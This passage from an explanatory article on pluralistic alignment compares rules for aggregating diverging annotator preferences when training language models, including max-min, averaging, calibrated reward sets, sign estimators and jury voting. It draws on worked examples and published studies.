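Shirali and colleagues use the problem of constants to argue against max-min. They consider rules that score a response using only each type's reward for it. Several reward functions can be compatible with people's choices. Under mild technical conditions, they prove that a rule must be a weighted sum of the types' rewards, possibly plus a constant, to rank responses the same way whichever of these functions it uses. They consider it natural to weight every person equally, which means optimizing the average reward.

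Their theorem assumes the Bradley–Terry scale, so it doesn't establish whether a confident group cares more or just answers more consistently. It also doesn't rule out min-max regret, which depends on each group's reward for both its best response and the response being evaluated.

Using recorded groups can produce a different result from pooling everyone's answers. Shirali and colleagues analyzed a Pew survey in which 5,101 Americans said how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. When they averaged the estimated rewards for Republicans, Democrats and everyone else, "not at all likely" ranked first. Pooled training follows the Borda count, which ranked the next most reluctant answer first, although it was each group's second or third choice.

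Optimizing the average takes more than anonymous comparisons, but linking two comparisons by the same person already allows an approximate correction to DPO. If d is the average reward difference between two responses and V is its variance across people, the share who choose the first response is approximately

σ(d) + ½ σ″(d) V

where σ″ is the second derivative of the logistic function. Plain DPO leaves out the second term. Linked comparisons make it possible to estimate V, because they show how often the same person would choose the same response twice. This needs annotator identifiers but no groups.

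An exact version requires a judgment from every type on every pair. It works because, under the Bradley–Terry model, the odds of everyone choosing A rather than everyone choosing B equal e raised to the sum of the types' reward differences. For example, if one person from P and one from Q compare Z with Y, both choose Z 26% of the time and both choose Y 21% of the time, so Z has the higher average reward when the two types count equally.

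The remaining 53% of cases, in which the two disagree, go unused. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types, this waste is unavoidable for any method that meets three conditions: it trains the language model directly, it finds the right answer given enough data, and it takes account of a pair of responses only through the probabilities that the trained and original models give them.

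The researchers tested the exact version of the method with Llama-3-8B and three simulated annotator types, who preferred long, short and medium-length text. Training on unanimous choices raised a reward model's agreement with the true average from 89.6% to 93.9%, and a DPO model's from 67.4% to 71.7%. They built the data by redrawing each pair's three choices until they were unanimous, so the comparison leaves out the cost of collecting judgments that the method can't use. As a more practical alternative, they suggest training a reward model for each type, averaging the rewards and relabeling the comparisons with the result, but this again requires finding the types.

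### What happens when the groups are wrong

Max-min doesn't weight groups by size, so a few coordinated annotators can gain a veto. Suppose six new people agree to always choose X. Their consistency gives them extreme fitted scores, say 4 for X and −2 for both Y and Z. Max-min then switches from Z to X, because the lowest score for Z is now −2 and the lowest for X is still 0. Min-max regret also switches to X, because any other response would give the newcomers a regret of 6 points. Averaging over people still selects Y.

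Careless annotators who click at random cause a different problem. Their reward function is flat, so it gives every response the same score. If that score is lower than the other groups' rewards, max-min training keeps selecting their cluster and learns nothing from it. Only the penalty for drifting then affects the model, pulling it back towards its original behavior. Under min-max regret, the cluster would be harmless, because its regret would be zero for every response.

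A developer could ignore clusters below a minimum size, but that would also exclude the small groups with legitimate preferences that max-min is meant to protect.

Protection also fails if EM merges a minority into a larger group. If it merged P and Q, the combined group's average values would be 0.37 for X, 0.63 for Y and 0.60 for Z. Max-min would pick Y, and the 112 members of P would get a response they value at 0.

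Splitting a group can change the result under rules that give every cluster equal weight. With P and Q weighted equally, Z has an average value of 0.6, while X and Y each have 0.5. If EM splits Q into two identical halves, Y's average rises to 0.67 and Y is chosen instead. This is a serious weakness, because the number of clusters can depend on how much data the developer collects. Max-min and min-max regret would both still pick Z after the split. In practice, splitting could affect them too, because smaller clusters have noisier reward models, and training that optimizes for the worst case may be responding to an estimation error.

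### Training without naming groups

Some methods are designed to account for disagreement without assigning anyone to a group. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) object to using either demographic groups or clusters. They argue that preferences change with context, that people with the same recorded traits can disagree sharply, and that narrow groups may have too little data.

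One method learns a small set of reward functions with weights that add up to 1. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of responses, the total weight of the reward functions that prefer one response equals the share of annotators who prefer it. The method needs several people's judgments of each pair, but no annotator identifiers. It fits one reward function to the observed shares, fits another to the remaining error, adjusts the weights, and repeats.

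When people split 63 to 37 between two responses, a single reward function gives one response all the weight, so its squared error is at least 0.37², or about 0.14. Halpern and colleagues trained sets of up to eight reward functions on four datasets, three of them with human judgments. Two to four functions were enough to beat the lowest average error that any single function could achieve, and the gains tapered off at about six. The comparison favors the sets because it ignores a pooled Bradley–Terry model's predicted probabilities, which could also come close to the observed shares.

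A calibrated set doesn't have to contain anyone's actual preferences. Suppose all 300 annotators always choose the response they value more. A set with 37% of the weight on P's ranking (X, Z, Y) and 63% on Q's (Y, Z, X) is perfectly calibrated. If we take 20 percentage points from each ranking and give 20 each to Z, X, Y and Y, X, Z, every pairwise share stays the same. The new set is therefore also calibrated, even though it includes a ranking with Z first and no annotator ranks Z first. Halpern and colleagues accept that the data can't identify the true preferences and aim only to match the shares.

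They suggest training a language model on each reward function. The chatbot could then show several answers, let users choose a model, or pick a model at random with probabilities equal to the weights. With the weights on P's and Q's rankings, random selection would give X 37% of the time and Y 63%, so the average value would be 0.37 for P's members and 0.63 for Q's. Always giving Z would be worth 0.6 to members of either group.

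Halpern and colleagues also show how to remove reward functions that disagree unusually often with the population, while limiting the loss of calibration. This could exclude the six coordinated annotators, but also a sincere minority with unusual tastes.

The sign estimator of Aouad and colleagues doesn't need groups either. It fits a single reward function to agree with as many individual choices as possible. Gradient descent can't directly maximize the number of correct predictions because that number changes in jumps, so in practice a logistic curve that grows steeper during training replaces it. Aouad and colleagues prove that when rewards are linear in known features and tastes are symmetric around the average, the error in the estimated direction of the average weights shrinks with the cube root of the number of comparisons, so halving the error takes about eight times as many.

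They tested the method on 200 simulated people, whom GPT-4o-mini imitated using real survey answers. With 200,000 comparisons, the estimator ranked just under 8% of response pairs differently from the true average, compared with about 13% for pooled training. It also did better than the sorting algorithm of Chakraborty and colleagues, which did better than pooling when it used two clusters but worse when it used three or five. However, each simulated user in that comparison made only five choices, which is very few for sorting people. In the version published in 2026, Aouad and colleagues report that the estimator also predicted preferences more accurately than the standard method and several group-based ones in tests that included real human feedback.

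P and Q don't satisfy the symmetry assumption. If people always choose the option they value more, Y wins 63% of its comparisons against each alternative, so the sign estimator would pick Y even if both clusters valued Z at 0.9.

*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* uses a jury of personal reward models, each a weighted sum of shared functions, to choose the chatbot's response. A language model drafts several responses, each juror ranks them, and a voting rule picks the winner. The rankings don't depend on the constants or scales of the jurors' rewards, so the vote avoids the comparability problem, but it also ignores how strongly jurors prefer one response to another. A jury of all 300 annotators would pick Y under any of the four voting rules in the study, even though everyone finds Z fairly good.

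The experiment used simulated jurors whose moral values the researcher specified to represent the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries. For each type of jury, the researcher drew 200 juries of 30 members. When all jurors came from the same century, the four voting rules agreed on the most frequent winner in seven of nine cases. With jurors from all three centuries, they agreed on only one of three questions. On a question about gender equality, plurality voting and instant runoff most often picked one response, while the Borda count and Copeland's method (which counts head-to-head victories) most often picked another. Even under a single rule, the most frequent winner came first in only 55% to 67% of draws, so a different random jury could easily have changed the answer.

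A developer can also update the jury over time by adding new people and removing jurors who joined more than a set number of periods ago. If the population's values shift by at most δ per period and the jury keeps people who joined in the last ω periods, outdated jurors add at most (ω − 1)δ/2 to the distance between the jury's values and the population's.

### The case for recorded groups and for inferred ones

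The strongest reasons to use recorded groups are legal and political. People can check how a chatbot treats a group they know they belong to. Anti-discrimination laws typically protect people on the basis of traits such as sex, race, religion and disability, but no law protects people for belonging to a cluster inferred from their preferences. When the recorded groups are nations, governments can also object on their citizens' behalf. Giving each nation one vote is a poor way to estimate what most people want, but countries sometimes agree to it, as in the UN General Assembly.

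Defenders of inferred groups can reply that averages over recorded groups hide the people who lose most. Suppose Z isn't available and a developer applies max-min to the three nations' average values. The rule picks Y, which gives the worst-off nations a tolerable-looking average of 0.49, made up of 49 people who value Y at 1 and 51 who value it at 0. The clusters would have shown the developer that Y gives 112 people nothing. Inferred groups also fit actual disagreement better than recorded ones on some tasks, such as judging whether a chatbot conversation is harmful, although recorded political views did about as well on political surveys.

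Reporting results only for clusters P and Q would hide a different problem, which is that choosing Y overrules the majority in two of the three nations. Checking results by cluster and by nation would reveal both problems, but if the two checks favor different responses, someone still has to decide whose loss matters more.

Juries offer another form of accountability, because an auditor can see how each juror's model ranked the responses and how the votes produced the winner. The reasons for a model's ranking are harder to explain, because the shared functions behind it have no built-in meaning. The person the model represents may also disagree with its vote, and would need a way to see and correct it.

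Shirali and colleagues argue for the average but accept that the choice of rule is a social and policy question. They note that a policymaker might give disadvantaged people more weight. That would require knowing who is disadvantaged, and people's choices between responses don't show this.
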